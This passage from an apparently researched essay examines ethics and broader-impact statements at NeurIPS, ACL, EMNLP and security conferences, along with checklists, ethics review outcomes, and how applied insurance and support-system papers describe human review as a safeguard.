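| Assigned to the subfield | The problems belong to all work of this kind | "not expected to introduce new negative societal impact beyond what is already known" |
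| Assigned to future work | Later research should deal with the problem | "further study of uncertainty quantification in meta-learning approaches will be essential" |

Under denied agency, 33 of the 231 statements (14%) mentioned malicious users and 41 (18%) mentioned use in a setting or for a purpose that the authors had not intended. For harm caused by bad input, such as biased training data, the paper gives 14% and a count of 23. One of these figures is presumably a misprint, because 23 is 10% of 231 and 14% would be about 32 statements.

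Liu and colleagues did not publish counts for the last three categories. Their category of denied responsibility includes 18 statements (7.8%) in which researchers wrote that theoretical work has no effect on society. It also includes 84 (36%) that discussed positive effects although NeurIPS had asked about negative ones. Including those 84 seems harsh, since the great majority also discussed negative effects.

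The figures on mitigation are harder to explain away. The NeurIPS guidelines asked authors to discuss how to mitigate any harm they identified, but only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way and only five (2.2%) reported carrying one out. At least 200 of the 231 did neither. Some of the proposals gave very little detail. In one statement, researchers warned that their algorithm could be used to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use it for harmful purposes, but not who should ensure this or how. In one of the five cases where authors carried out a mitigation, the harm was the energy used in training large models, and the mitigation was the more efficient algorithm they had proposed.

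Not all of these statements are evasions, since someone who publishes a way of storing video cannot control what other people do with it. But researchers usually control some decisions, such as whether to release the code, which uses to warn against and which tests to run first. Liu and colleagues object that describing a method as neutral separates design from deployment too sharply. They also suggest that describing harm as beyond one's control may strengthen the belief that it is, though they cannot test this with their data.

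Assigning responsibility to practitioners is reasonable if a paper's authors also tell them what to look for. Liu and colleagues found that authors mostly asked for "caution" or "care" and left the task large and undefined. Like the insurance adjuster who has to sign every letter but can't see the weather record, these practitioners have the power to act but lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which often only a paper's authors could provide.

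The argument from the subfield is more convincing if an equivalent method is already freely available, since one more version may change little. It is less convincing when authors claim in the same paper to have improved substantially on existing methods. And if every author in a field makes this argument, nobody takes responsibility for the field's combined effects, which is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

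The attention to malicious users also affects which mitigations authors consider, since the obvious step against a bad actor is to restrict access to the code or data. Nobody was malicious in the storm case, where the insurer used the model for its intended purpose. Liu and colleagues advise authors to consider harm by well-intentioned users too. They suggest making a model more transparent or its limitations better understood, which would also provide information that an overseer needs.

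### Language and security research

Researchers in other fields have counted different things, so their results are hard to compare. In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, Benotti and Blackburn (2022) studied the 572 long papers at ACL 2021, where an ethics section was optional. Ninety of the papers (15.7%) had one, as did 141 of 604 papers (23.3%) a year later. Benotti and Blackburn recorded which topics the 90 sections from 2021 covered, without judging how well they were covered. Of these sections, 74% described benefits, 52% possible harms and 23% harms to vulnerable groups. The remaining 20% covered none of these topics, and most of them consisted of what Benotti and Blackburn call a disclaimer, for example that the work had no risks or that the authors had paid crowdworkers fairly.

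*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection, EthiCon, which contains 1,580 statements from 2022 and 2023. Two authors sorted the statements into categories, and a third person settled disagreements. The two authors' agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Of the 1,100 statements from 2023, 67% contained a disclaimer, 40% named concerns, 37% listed actions the writers had taken and 27% gave advice. A statement could fall into several categories.

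The 20% and 67% figures for disclaimers, two years apart, are not comparable. Benotti and Blackburn counted a section as a disclaimer only if it discussed no benefits or harms, whereas Karamolegkou and colleagues counted every statement that contained one. The 37% also doesn't show that language researchers mitigate harm far more often than NeurIPS 2021 authors. The example of "actions" in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* mentions using a freely licensed dataset, requiring a signed agreement before sharing the new data and employing experts as annotators. Apart from the signed agreement, these steps concern the conduct of the research more than its later effects. The insurer's researchers could truthfully list licensed data and well-paid annotators without making the claimant any safer.

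Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, recruited online, about their concerns. The public and the professionals shared many of these, including bias and misinformation, but unemployment, the replacement of people and impersonation came up more often in the survey than in the statements. Members of the public also raised many concerns that were not in the collection, while the professionals mostly raised ones that were already there. Authors may therefore omit some harms because they and their colleagues rarely think of them.

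Computer security has a longer tradition of discussing research ethics, but most of its papers don't discuss it. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024. They found nothing about ethics in 839 of them (73%), most of which offered theory, proofs, system designs or ways of detecting vulnerabilities. Papers discussed ethics most often when the research itself could hurt someone and a review board might ask questions. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Only 159 of all the papers (14%) discussed the balance between risks and benefits or how to reduce the risks.

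Later harm is a particular concern for a small group of security papers that present AI agents that break into computer systems. These agents help defenders test their own networks but could also help criminals. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 such papers from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledged that someone could misuse the work, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to these agents. Including papers that gave general security advice brings the number to 17.

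This count covers only what authors reported, and some may have done more. In 23 papers the authors did not mention whether the code was available, and Happe and Cito counted withholding it as a countermeasure only if the authors gave security as the reason. Even so, authors reported a concrete countermeasure in only seven of the 31 papers where they acknowledged potential misuse. The current ICML rules similarly expect authors to identify risks but only "strongly encourage" them to propose mitigations where feasible.

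### What a short statement can prove

A short or evasive statement is not enough to show that its authors did not care, because there are several other explanations to rule out first. Liu and colleagues write only that authors "seem" to lack a sense of agency.

Lack of space does little to explain why many statements were short. In 2020 statements did not count towards the page limit, yet half were 138 words or fewer. In 2021 any discussion of harm did count. NeurIPS added a page to make up for this, but authors could fill it with other material. The median for statements in the main text that year was 113 words, which is somewhat shorter, but NeurIPS had also made statements optional.

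Weak incentives probably explain more. Ashurst and colleagues report a survey of 50 researchers in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements, and authors who described a serious harm in detail gave reviewers a reason to raise concerns and could expect little in return. Some authors also seem to have confused the statement with the "broader impact" sections of grant applications, which tend to emphasise benefits. The review *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in the field underuse statements and often fail to engage with the ethics of their work. It recommends collecting the statement when authors register their abstract, so that they do not write it as an afterthought.

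The ACL figures are consistent with scrutiny affecting what authors write. Sections in papers that reviewers had marked for ethics review were nearly twice as long as the others and more often described harms (69% versus 43%). But reviewers mark papers that look risky, so some of the difference must come from the papers' topics. The section "What checklists and ethics reviewers change" discusses this problem.

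Some authors may have had little harm to report. At NeurIPS 2020, 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on social aspects of machine learning. These rates would probably be more alike if authors opted out mainly from indifference, unless theorists are much more indifferent than everyone else. However, NeurIPS had told authors they could opt out if their work was very theoretical, so many may have opted out simply because they were allowed to.

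Published text also leaves out decisions that the authors made earlier. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had abandoned ideas because they could find no ethical way to pursue them. No content analysis of published papers could detect this. Other interviewees kept an ethics section in their standard template for papers, so a section may exist before anyone has thought about the particular project. (All 24 had agreed to an interview about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most.)

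Stock sentences are the hardest to interpret. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors wrote, without giving a reason, that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", a sentence NeurIPS had offered them. ICML later offered its own stock text, which *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes as boilerplate for authors "who didn't feel they had much to say". Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use it, or of stock sentences in ICLR's optional statements. The ICML count would be easy to make, since the wording is fixed and the statements are public. But even a very high count would not prove that authors are indifferent, because the organisers tell them that the text is enough in many cases.

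The studies are better evidence of what readers could learn from the statements than of what authors thought or did. A company that read any of those 200 or more NeurIPS statements before using the method it described would not have learned of any step to take against the harms.

### Whether theory is too far from use

The case for exempting theoretical work is serious. A single proof may be used in hundreds of products its author has never heard of. The author does not know who will use those products or what safeguards they will have, and so does not meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. The people who build the products know far more. If a conference makes theorists write about harm, the result may be guesswork, or "speculative fiction", a phrase Nanayakkara and colleagues quote when discussing whether computer scientists are prepared for the task.

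Theorists disagree about whether their work has consequences. In the sample of 300 statements from NeurIPS 2020, 27 gave the theoretical nature of the work as a reason for expecting no consequences, or no negative or ethical ones. In another 30, the authors called their work theoretical but described possible or indirect effects. Three quarters of the papers in the theory category contained some kind of statement, although authors were allowed to leave it out. A further group wrote that the consequences of purely theoretical work are difficult to foresee, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than that there are none.

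One answer is that an author who cannot foresee a product can often foresee a kind of use. One theoretical paper at NeurIPS 2020 states that its results might help in designing security tools that prevent people's online activities from leaking private information. Benotti and Blackburn, who had often heard colleagues call their work "completely theoretical", give the example of a paper on adding knowledge of grammar to language models. The paper states that it could not explain why some languages benefited more than others. That is a useful warning for anyone who plans to use the method in a neglected language, though this work is much closer to practical use than a proof is.

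An ethics statement for a paper of proofs does better to discuss their assumptions. One NeurIPS 2020 paper lists as a possible downside that its theoretical guarantees depend on an assumption being correct. The researchers knew this better than anyone else did, and they could report it without speculating about society. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a model will wrongly refuse at most 1% of valid insurance claims, provided that future claims resemble past ones. A new kind of storm damage would break that condition. Even without knowing of the insurer, the theorist can explain the condition in plain language and add that the guarantee fails without it. An adjuster who looks at one file at a time has no way to discover this.

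The theorem already states the assumption, but in notation that many practitioners won't read, and the authors who told practitioners to pay attention to "our assumptions" did little to make it easier for them. An ethics statement for work far from practical use therefore needn't forecast harms, but it should give the conditions under which the result stops holding. For some results, even the assumptions have no practical meaning yet, and "not applicable" is then an honest answer. One security researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues complained that many cryptography papers are "just so pure math" that they raise no ethical question, and regarded this distance from the real world as a problem in itself.

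### Appeals to human oversight

None of these seven studies of papers at NeurIPS, ACL and the security conferences coded appeals to human oversight as a separate category, so they don't measure how often authors respond to a possible harm by writing that a person will review the output. The closest figure is in a list of frequent words by Ashurst and colleagues, where "human" appears 415 times, but the word has too many other uses for that count to help. The practice may be more common in industry-track papers, which the section "How papers and policies on deployed systems describe human review" covers.

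Such appeals do occur inside broader categories. Nanayakkara and colleagues include human-in-the-loop methods, such as checking outputs in personalised medicine, in their category of recommendations for safe and effective use. That category covers 62 of the 300 statements, but it also includes calls for regulation, more robust models and ways of detecting misuse, so human review could account for most of the 62 or only a few.

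In other cases, it is unclear who the person is or when they would act. One statement in EthiCon warned that the model might make biased predictions and suggested "carefully examining those potential issues" in any real-world application. This could mean testing the system before it is used, having a person check each prediction, or auditing it occasionally. A mitigation proposed at NeurIPS 2021 would involve people only during training, by collecting data on human preferences and using it to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment.

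In research on agents that break into computer systems, a true statement about human control can be irrelevant to the main harm. Happe and Cito found that 49 of 54 papers (91%) described some protection for the experiment, such as an isolated test network or a person who confirms the agent's actions. They counted all these protections together, so the number of papers with human confirmation is unknown. A person who approves each command can stop the agent from damaging the wrong machine during the research. But researchers released the code or the attack prompts for half of the 54 papers, and anyone who obtains the code can remove the approval step.

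## What checklists and ethics reviewers change

Without prompting, most authors write little about mitigation. Conferences can push them to do more by requiring everyone to answer set questions, or by having an ethics reviewer read the papers that look risky.

### The checklists from EMNLP 2025

In August 2026 Jinnath and Zhao released an analysis of the published checklists from EMNLP 2025, one of the main conferences on language processing. They studied 3,214 papers, of which 1,809 were from the main programme and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier for papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation. Each checklist had 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers.

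The checklists are PDF files with tick boxes, which software reads badly. An early attempt was about 75% accurate on 30 papers, because the program misread boxes or lost the authors' explanations. In the final version, a program converted each checklist to text, then a language model (GPT 5.4-mini) tidied the explanations and read the boxes from an image of the page. Jinnath and Zhao checked 2,911 items from 71 papers by hand and found three errors. The extraction is therefore reliable, and the remaining doubts are about what the answers mean.

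According to one paper's abstract, 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work, 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were poor or in bad faith, and 6% of checklists contained contradictions.

The 53% comes from question A2, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" A "no" means that the paper doesn't discuss risks, which might be because the author thinks the work is harmless or because they ran out of space. Jinnath and Zhao mention only 223 "no" answers to A2 in the main programme, about 12% of its papers, so most of the 53% presumably answered "not applicable". That answer is closer to denying that there are risks, but authors don't have to explain it. A "yes" doesn't guarantee that the paper discusses risks, because some authors who answered yes pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. Jinnath and Zhao did not count how many did this.

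The 44.9% figure is based on word counts. Of 2,074 explanations for "no" answers in the main programme, 213 were empty and 721 had ten words or fewer, and Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as failures. They acknowledge that a short explanation can be adequate. Their appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of what authors should write, but it has eight words and would fail. A long explanation can also be useless, and no word count can show bad faith. The empty explanations are better evidence. They make up 10% of all explanations, 17% of those for the question about risks and 3% of those for the question about using AI assistants. Jinnath and Zhao recommend banning empty explanations, which seems sensible. They also recommend a minimum word count, which authors could meet by padding.

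The 6% does not match the results in the body of the paper, where 281 main-programme checklists (15.5%) and 18.1% of those in Findings contain a contradiction. For example, an author might answer that the research had no human annotators or participants, and then that an ethics board had approved the collection of data from them. Jinnath and Zhao blame carelessness, but the checklist's wording may be part of the cause. Of the 281 checklists, 171 had a contradiction in the part on "scientific artifacts", meaning code, datasets and models. An author who did not think of someone else's software package as an artifact could answer no to the main question and then truthfully report citing its creators. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the follow-up questions after a "no", which would prevent these contradictions whatever their cause.

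These figures do not show whether filling in the form changed a paper, since there is no comparison group without a checklist. According to Jinnath and Zhao, an earlier study by Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge (2023) covered 10,405 anonymous submissions with an older reproducibility checklist and found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. The reason may be that careful researchers do more of what the form recommends and also write better papers. But any author who hears of the result has a reason to tick "yes", and some authors in that study had given the same answer to every question. The EMNLP data include only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether the pattern also holds for questions about risk.

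### Which papers reach an ethics reviewer

Ordinary reviewers rarely agree on which papers to flag for an ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, but more than one reviewer flagged the same paper in only eight cases. As an experiment, NeurIPS also had two independent committees review each of 882 papers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about one time in seven.

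The ethics reviewers agreed more often. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in the other 26%.

Reviewers flag many papers by mistake. Of the 419 papers flagged in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, 103 had no apparent ethical issue, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Reviewers gave no reason for flagging more than 112 papers. They also missed papers with clear problems, which the organisers tried to find by searching for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition".

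The workload of ethics reviewers at NeurIPS has grown. Reviewers flagged 502 papers in 2023, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023), and 958 in 2024, or 5.48% (NeurIPS, 2024), while the number of ethics reviewers fell slightly, from 396 to 377. NeurIPS does not seem to have published a count for 2025 or 2026.

For language conferences, ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* has figures up to 2026. Seven of its 17 rows are blank, even though ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* lists reporting after the reviews as one of the chairs' main duties. The table below combines some of the other rows with the NeurIPS figures. NAACL and EACL are the conferences of ACL's North American and European chapters.

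| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | – | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 (recommended) | 4 (recommended) |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | – | 4 (recommended) |
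| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

In 2020, NeurIPS and EMNLP rejected ten of the 28 papers they reviewed for ethics, a far higher rate than at any later conference in the table. The later conferences sent many milder cases to review. At ACL 2025, for example, 24 of the 154 papers sent to review had no real issue and 68 had minor ones. The lower rejection rates therefore don't show that reviewers have become more lenient.

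The zeros for EACL 2026 are uncertain. The ethics chair did not meet the program chairs until after the acceptance notices had gone out, and only then learned that no papers had been conditionally accepted. Some of the chairs who decided on papers may have used the ethics reviews, but the ethics chair did not know whether they had.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

The NeurIPS 2020 program chairs, quoted in the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), said that some conditional acceptances required a clearer discussion of risks and mitigations. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, which seems to conflict with the four rejections. Prunkl and colleagues describe the rule as barring rejection solely because of a paper's impact statement, which probably explains the discrepancy, since reviewers could still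 object to the research itself.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews for 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended identifying or discussing an ethical issue in 49 reviews (51%) and taking a step towards mitigation in 26 (27.1%), with some reviews recommending both. They suggested adding material in 64 reviews (66.7%) and removing material in only six (6.3%).

Even a recommendation about mitigation could be a request for more text. One paper demonstrated an attack on privacy, and the reviewer wrote that the authors would ideally supply a defence, but that "a more robust discussion of potential protection mechanisms" would also be useful. Other reviewers wanted changes to the work itself. One advised removing experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive, and another asked for results on different kinds of faces. In a third case, the authors agreed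 to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and each time they agreed to adopt at least some of the suggestions. The conference checked the changes only for conditionally accepted papers, so some authors may not have made the changes they agreed to.

These percentages cover only about a fifth of the ethics reviews, which Bengio and colleagues count as at least 452 in total. NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers only if the authors agreed, so the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public. The overall share of reviews recommending mitigation would be 6% if none of the private reviews recommended it and 85% if all of them did, compared with 27.1% among the public ones. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but it could easily be higher than 27.1%. A paper that needs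 one more paragraph is easier to accept than one that needs new experiments, so the more demanding reviews may be among the private ones. However, the main track rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, so nearly all of the 215 were rejected for other reasons or withdrawn by their authors.

There is some evidence that the two groups differ. Authors replied to 58% of the public reviews but only 31% of all reviews, which implies they replied to roughly 24% of the private ones. Authors who had already seen poor scores from the ordinary reviewers probably had less reason to reply.

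A repeat of the study would have an even larger gap, because NeurIPS now requires authors' consent even for accepted papers, and authors who received the most critical reviews have the most reason to refuse.

At NAACL 2021, reviewers flagged nine of 128 industry-track submissions (7%) and 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions (8%), so they did not treat applied work as riskier. The conference had an ethics committee of 38 reviewers and two chairs, and nobody reviewed a paper from their own country, to protect members from pressure at home. Of the 30 reviewed papers that still had a chance of acceptance, the chairs considered 11 acceptable as they stood, recommended conditions for 15 and advised rejecting four.

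Seven papers received conditional acceptance, and six of them met the conditions, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. Most of the conditions required researchers to explain how they had obtained approval for work with human subjects, or whether they had followed the terms of service of the websites where they collected data. Such conditions protect the people whose data the researchers used, but would not help people affected by the finished system, such as the claimant.

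ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) provides the best evidence on what happens after an ethics review. Under ACL Rolling Review, authors receive their reviews before deciding whether to commit the paper to a particular conference. Authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical issues to ACL 2024, but only seven of the 26 with major issues. After considering the authors' responses, ACL rejected four of those seven and accepted three. The ethics reviews may have discouraged some authors from committing their papers, but papers with major ethical issues may also have had worse scientific reviews, and authors could have sent the same paper elsewhere.

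### Whether reviewers question who is responsible

Neither Liu and colleagues nor the organisers counted how often an ethics reviewer disputed whom the authors had made responsible for preventing harm. The forms do not encourage reviewers to raise the issue. Reviewers who flagged a paper at NeurIPS in 2023 had to choose at least one of eight areas of concern, none of which was about oversight or the division of responsibility. Of 395 flagged papers in the main track, they marked 122 for bias and discrimination and 76 for inappropriate applications and impact.

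When the reviewers quoted by Liu and colleagues discuss responsibility, they sometimes excuse the authors from it. One reviewer defended a paper that used two ethically questionable datasets on the grounds that others already used them widely, and wrote that their use "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". In 14 of the 96 reviews (14.6%), the reviewer described the issue as part of a larger one in the field, and some of these reviewers gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. Authors make the same argument when they write that a problem belongs to their whole subfield.

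Other reviewers did not accept this kind of excuse. When one group of authors answered a concern about how much data their method needed by saying, in effect, that every other method had the same problem, the reviewer called this an important first step that did not address the core issues. That exchange concerned the authors' own responsibility. A reviewer challenging the insurer's ethics statement would also have to ask what share of the model's errors the adjusters catch. If the reviewer only asked for more discussion, the researchers could add that adjusters sometimes miss errors, which would not help the claimant.

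In the current ACL guidance, *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, Li and Ducel list failure to discuss ways of mitigating harm as a possible issue, along with neglect of robustness and security in systems "close to or in production deployment". They do not list a safeguard that depends on a person who lacks the time or information to do the job, though reviewers could still raise it. The guidance is also inconsistent about scope. One passage limits ethics chairs to issues in "the execution of the research", but under another, reviewers should consider harmful applications. Under the first passage, the review would not cover an insurer's use of its adjusters.

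In their report, the ethics chairs of ACL 2024 urged caution about systems whose predictions can greatly affect people's lives, "whether they are monitored by human experts or not". Human monitoring evidently did not settle their concerns. However, this was general advice, and they do not mention asking any particular authors to show that the monitoring worked.

### Review as education

Organisers could reply that such criticism misunderstands the purpose of ethics reviews. Bengio and colleagues call the reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and say they are meant to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. NeurIPS therefore assigned ethics reviewers in 2021 even to papers unlikely to be accepted. The NAACL committee did the same and considered a punitive process counterproductive, since few papers are wholly ethical or wholly unethical. Luccioni and colleagues also prefer establishing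 norms to penalising authors.

This is a reasonable defence against anyone who judges the process by its few rejections. Harsher penalties could make statements worse, because authors who expect to be punished for describing a harm have a reason to leave it out. The NAACL committee also points out that an ethics section cannot repair a study whose data collection violated people's privacy. Authors who learn this from one review may design their next study differently, and a count of conditional acceptances would not show that change.

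Ethics reviews should then be judged by whether authors learn from them, and there is little evidence that they do. Bengio and colleagues say that some authors reported benefiting from the reviews and improved their papers significantly, but don't say how many. Authors never replied to 69% of the reviews that year. At ACL 2021 the committee used stock text for common issues, which covered 110 of the 195 papers it reviewed. Stock text saves work when many authors have made the same omission, but it is unlikely to teach them much about their own system. Other researchers can learn from a review only if it is public. Luccioni and colleagues see a clear educational benefit in publishing reviews but worry that it could attract unhelpful public attention.

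Organisers also often do not check whether authors follow the advice. At EMNLP 2022, 15 papers were conditionally accepted, and another 29 received specific ethics comments with no check on whether the authors acted on them.

Papers flagged for ethics review at ACL 2021 had longer ethics sections, but the review may not be the reason. Flagged papers covered different topics, and their ethics sections may have been just as long before an ethics reviewer saw them. A better test would compare the submitted and final versions of each paper to see whether flagged papers changed more than similar unflagged ones. Researchers could try this at ICML, which now publishes both versions of accepted papers. They would also need to count new tests or safeguards separately from new paragraphs.

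## How papers and policies on deployed systems describe human review

A claim that a person checks the output matters most when a system already handles real cases. People who write about such systems, unlike theorists, can often find out how many cases the staff review and how long each review takes. Some work for the large companies that build models, and others publish in the industry tracks of conferences.

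### Company research on high-risk uses

The large model companies publish little about the uses where human review would matter most. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk areas and found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 academic papers (6% of the universities' output). They adjusted these counts for joint authorship, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

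| Area | Examples of search words | Company papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 7 | 15 |
| Behaviour | persuasion, sycophancy | 6 | 16 |
| Commerce | marketing, hiring | 5 | 16 |
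| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 |

The 4% overstates the share of papers that deal with decisions about people. More than a third of the company papers are in the accuracy row, which covers factual and coding errors of any kind. Medicine, finance and commerce together account for at most 23 company papers (1.5%) and 105 academic ones (2.9%). Many of these are not about risk, since Strauss and colleagues class only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as research on safety or reliability.

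The search also missed relevant papers. Its listed keywords include "health insurance" but no other kind of insurance, so it would probably have excluded a paper on storm claims. The five companies mainly build models, so a paper from an insurer, bank or hospital about using one of those models would be in the collection only if it had a co-author at one of the eleven institutions.

Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the company papers and 12% of the academic ones, so the low count does not mean that companies neglect safety in general. But company researchers increasingly concentrate on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in the collection on moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in products. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from the models themselves.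 Counts of papers cannot test either explanation, and a company might also study its products carefully without publishing the results.

Outsiders have done most of the research on how companies handle such risks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers, of which 87% have academic authors and about 20% have authors in industry. Academics can interview an insurer's adjusters but usually can't see the log of which recommendations the adjusters overturned. The field is young, with two papers in 2019 and 49 in 2024. Of the 161 papers, 130 include participants from the United States and only nine include any from Asia.

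### The industry tracks

Papers about consequential uses are easier to find in the industry tracks. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) list 193 industry-track papers. Judging by their titles, 16 are about health or medicine, seven about banking, payments or finance, and five about harmful or rule-breaking content. One is about searching for job candidates, another is about reviewing applications for public funding, and no title mentions insurance.

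Three of the titles contain the phrase "in-the-loop". One paper is about AI agents that learn from human guidance, one about continuously improving a customer-support system, and one about a benchmark for detecting cyberbullying. In all three, the phrase seems to have its machine-learning sense, in which people help build or test a system. Titles are weak evidence, though, and many authors who rely on human review would not mention it in the title.

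Nobody seems to have counted how often authors in these tracks offer human review as a safeguard. The largest study of ethics checklists, by Jinnath and Zhao, leaves out the industry track of EMNLP 2025, so the papers closest to deployment have received less scrutiny than others from the same conference.

ACL's 2026 call for industry papers, *Industry Track*, makes an ethics section optional, but papers that use sensitive data or perform sensitive tasks without discussing the ethical issues "will not be accepted". The ethics discussion does not count towards the six-page limit, so lack of space does not justify omitting it. Alikhani and Prabhakaran's guidelines for ordinary research papers are more lenient about a missing ethics section. EACL's 2027 industry track also makes the ethics section optional but requires a section on limitations.

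Neither requirement ensures that a reader learns how human review works. An insurer's researchers could satisfy the ACL rule by discussing privacy and bias and adding that a trained adjuster makes the final decision. The call lists oversight among the methodological issues that make deployment difficult and invites papers on "Human-in-the-Loop approaches to application development", but it does not ask authors who rely on an overseer to describe the overseer's job.

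Several ordinary rules of the track make such a claim hard to check:

- Review is double-blind, and authors may not reveal their employer even through a screenshot or trade name. A reviewer therefore cannot find out whether this particular insurer has a history of rushed claims handling.
- The data may be proprietary, so the reviewer may have no way to recalculate an error rate.
- Authors can put details of user studies in an appendix, which reviewers do not have to read.
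- A system need not be in use yet. ACL accepts "emerging" systems if there is evidence that their developers intend to deploy them, and for those the sentence about an adjuster is a plan.

Anonymity protects authors from bias, and without proprietary data there would be far fewer papers about real products. But together the two rules mean that a reviewer often has to trust what the authors say about their staff.

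The track's reviewers and area chairs may recognise an implausible claim about human review. *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the proceedings of that industry track, lists 29 area chairs, 22 of whom have a company affiliation. Area chairs supervise the reviewing of a group of papers, and they or the reviewers decide which ones to flag for the ethics committee. Someone who has run a review team knows that five minutes per file is not much. But they may also have mentioned trained reviewers in their own papers and see nothing odd in another paper doing so.

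### Human review in four applied papers

Four works from 2026 illustrate how people who build deployed systems describe human review. Three are about insurance, the invented insurer's business, and the fourth is about a customer-support chatbot. They were chosen for their subjects, so they can't show how common any practice is.

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) is about underwriting, the process of deciding whether to insure a customer and on what terms. It follows a principle of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a group of American regulators, that AI should inform human decisions and not replace them. It states that human-in-the-loop designs "have proven effective across multiple high-stakes domains". It cites radiology, where a physician must review the anomalies that AI flags; legal work, where an attorney must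 review AI-assisted output; and online retail, where people validate high-risk details in product catalogues.

These examples show that human review is common and sometimes compulsory, but not that it is effective. A reader of the insurer's ethics statement could wrongly treat the existence of an adjuster as evidence that the adjuster's review is effective. The section "Experiments on catching errors and assigning blame" covers measurements of how many errors reviewers catch.

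The underwriting paper also reports that AI tools have cut underwriting time by roughly 30% at some insurers and raised accuracy by about 40%. The time saving is harmless if it comes from less typing, but less so if it comes from reading a summary instead of the file, because the system under review produces the summary.

In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at PCMI Corporation, trained language models on millions of past warranty claims to read the description of a problem and recommend a corrective action. They confined the model to an initial step in processing a claim, to speed up adjusters' decisions. The model does not decide the claim, so the adjuster still has a decision to make.

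Mo and colleagues evaluated the recommendations with automatic measures of similarity in meaning and with human judges. They conclude that their training brings the model's output closer to real operational data. For an overseer, this resemblance to past practice has drawbacks as well as benefits. Suppose adjusters have long tended to recommend replacing parts that a mechanic could repair. A model trained on their records will probably learn to do the same, and its recommendations will look right to an adjuster who has the same habit. Review would then catch few of these mistakes. To notice the problem, an adjuster would need information from outside the records, such as a mechanic's inspection.

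Human judges in an evaluation also have a different job from adjusters. A judge decides whether a recommendation is good and usually has nothing else to do, while an adjuster has a queue of customers. High marks from the judges are evidence about the model, but little evidence of what a busy adjuster would do with a bad recommendation.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a report on a prototype, calls for research on when a low confidence score or a complex claim should trigger human review, and on when professionals should override a recommendation. It also suggests comparing the answers of several language models to see how much they vary.

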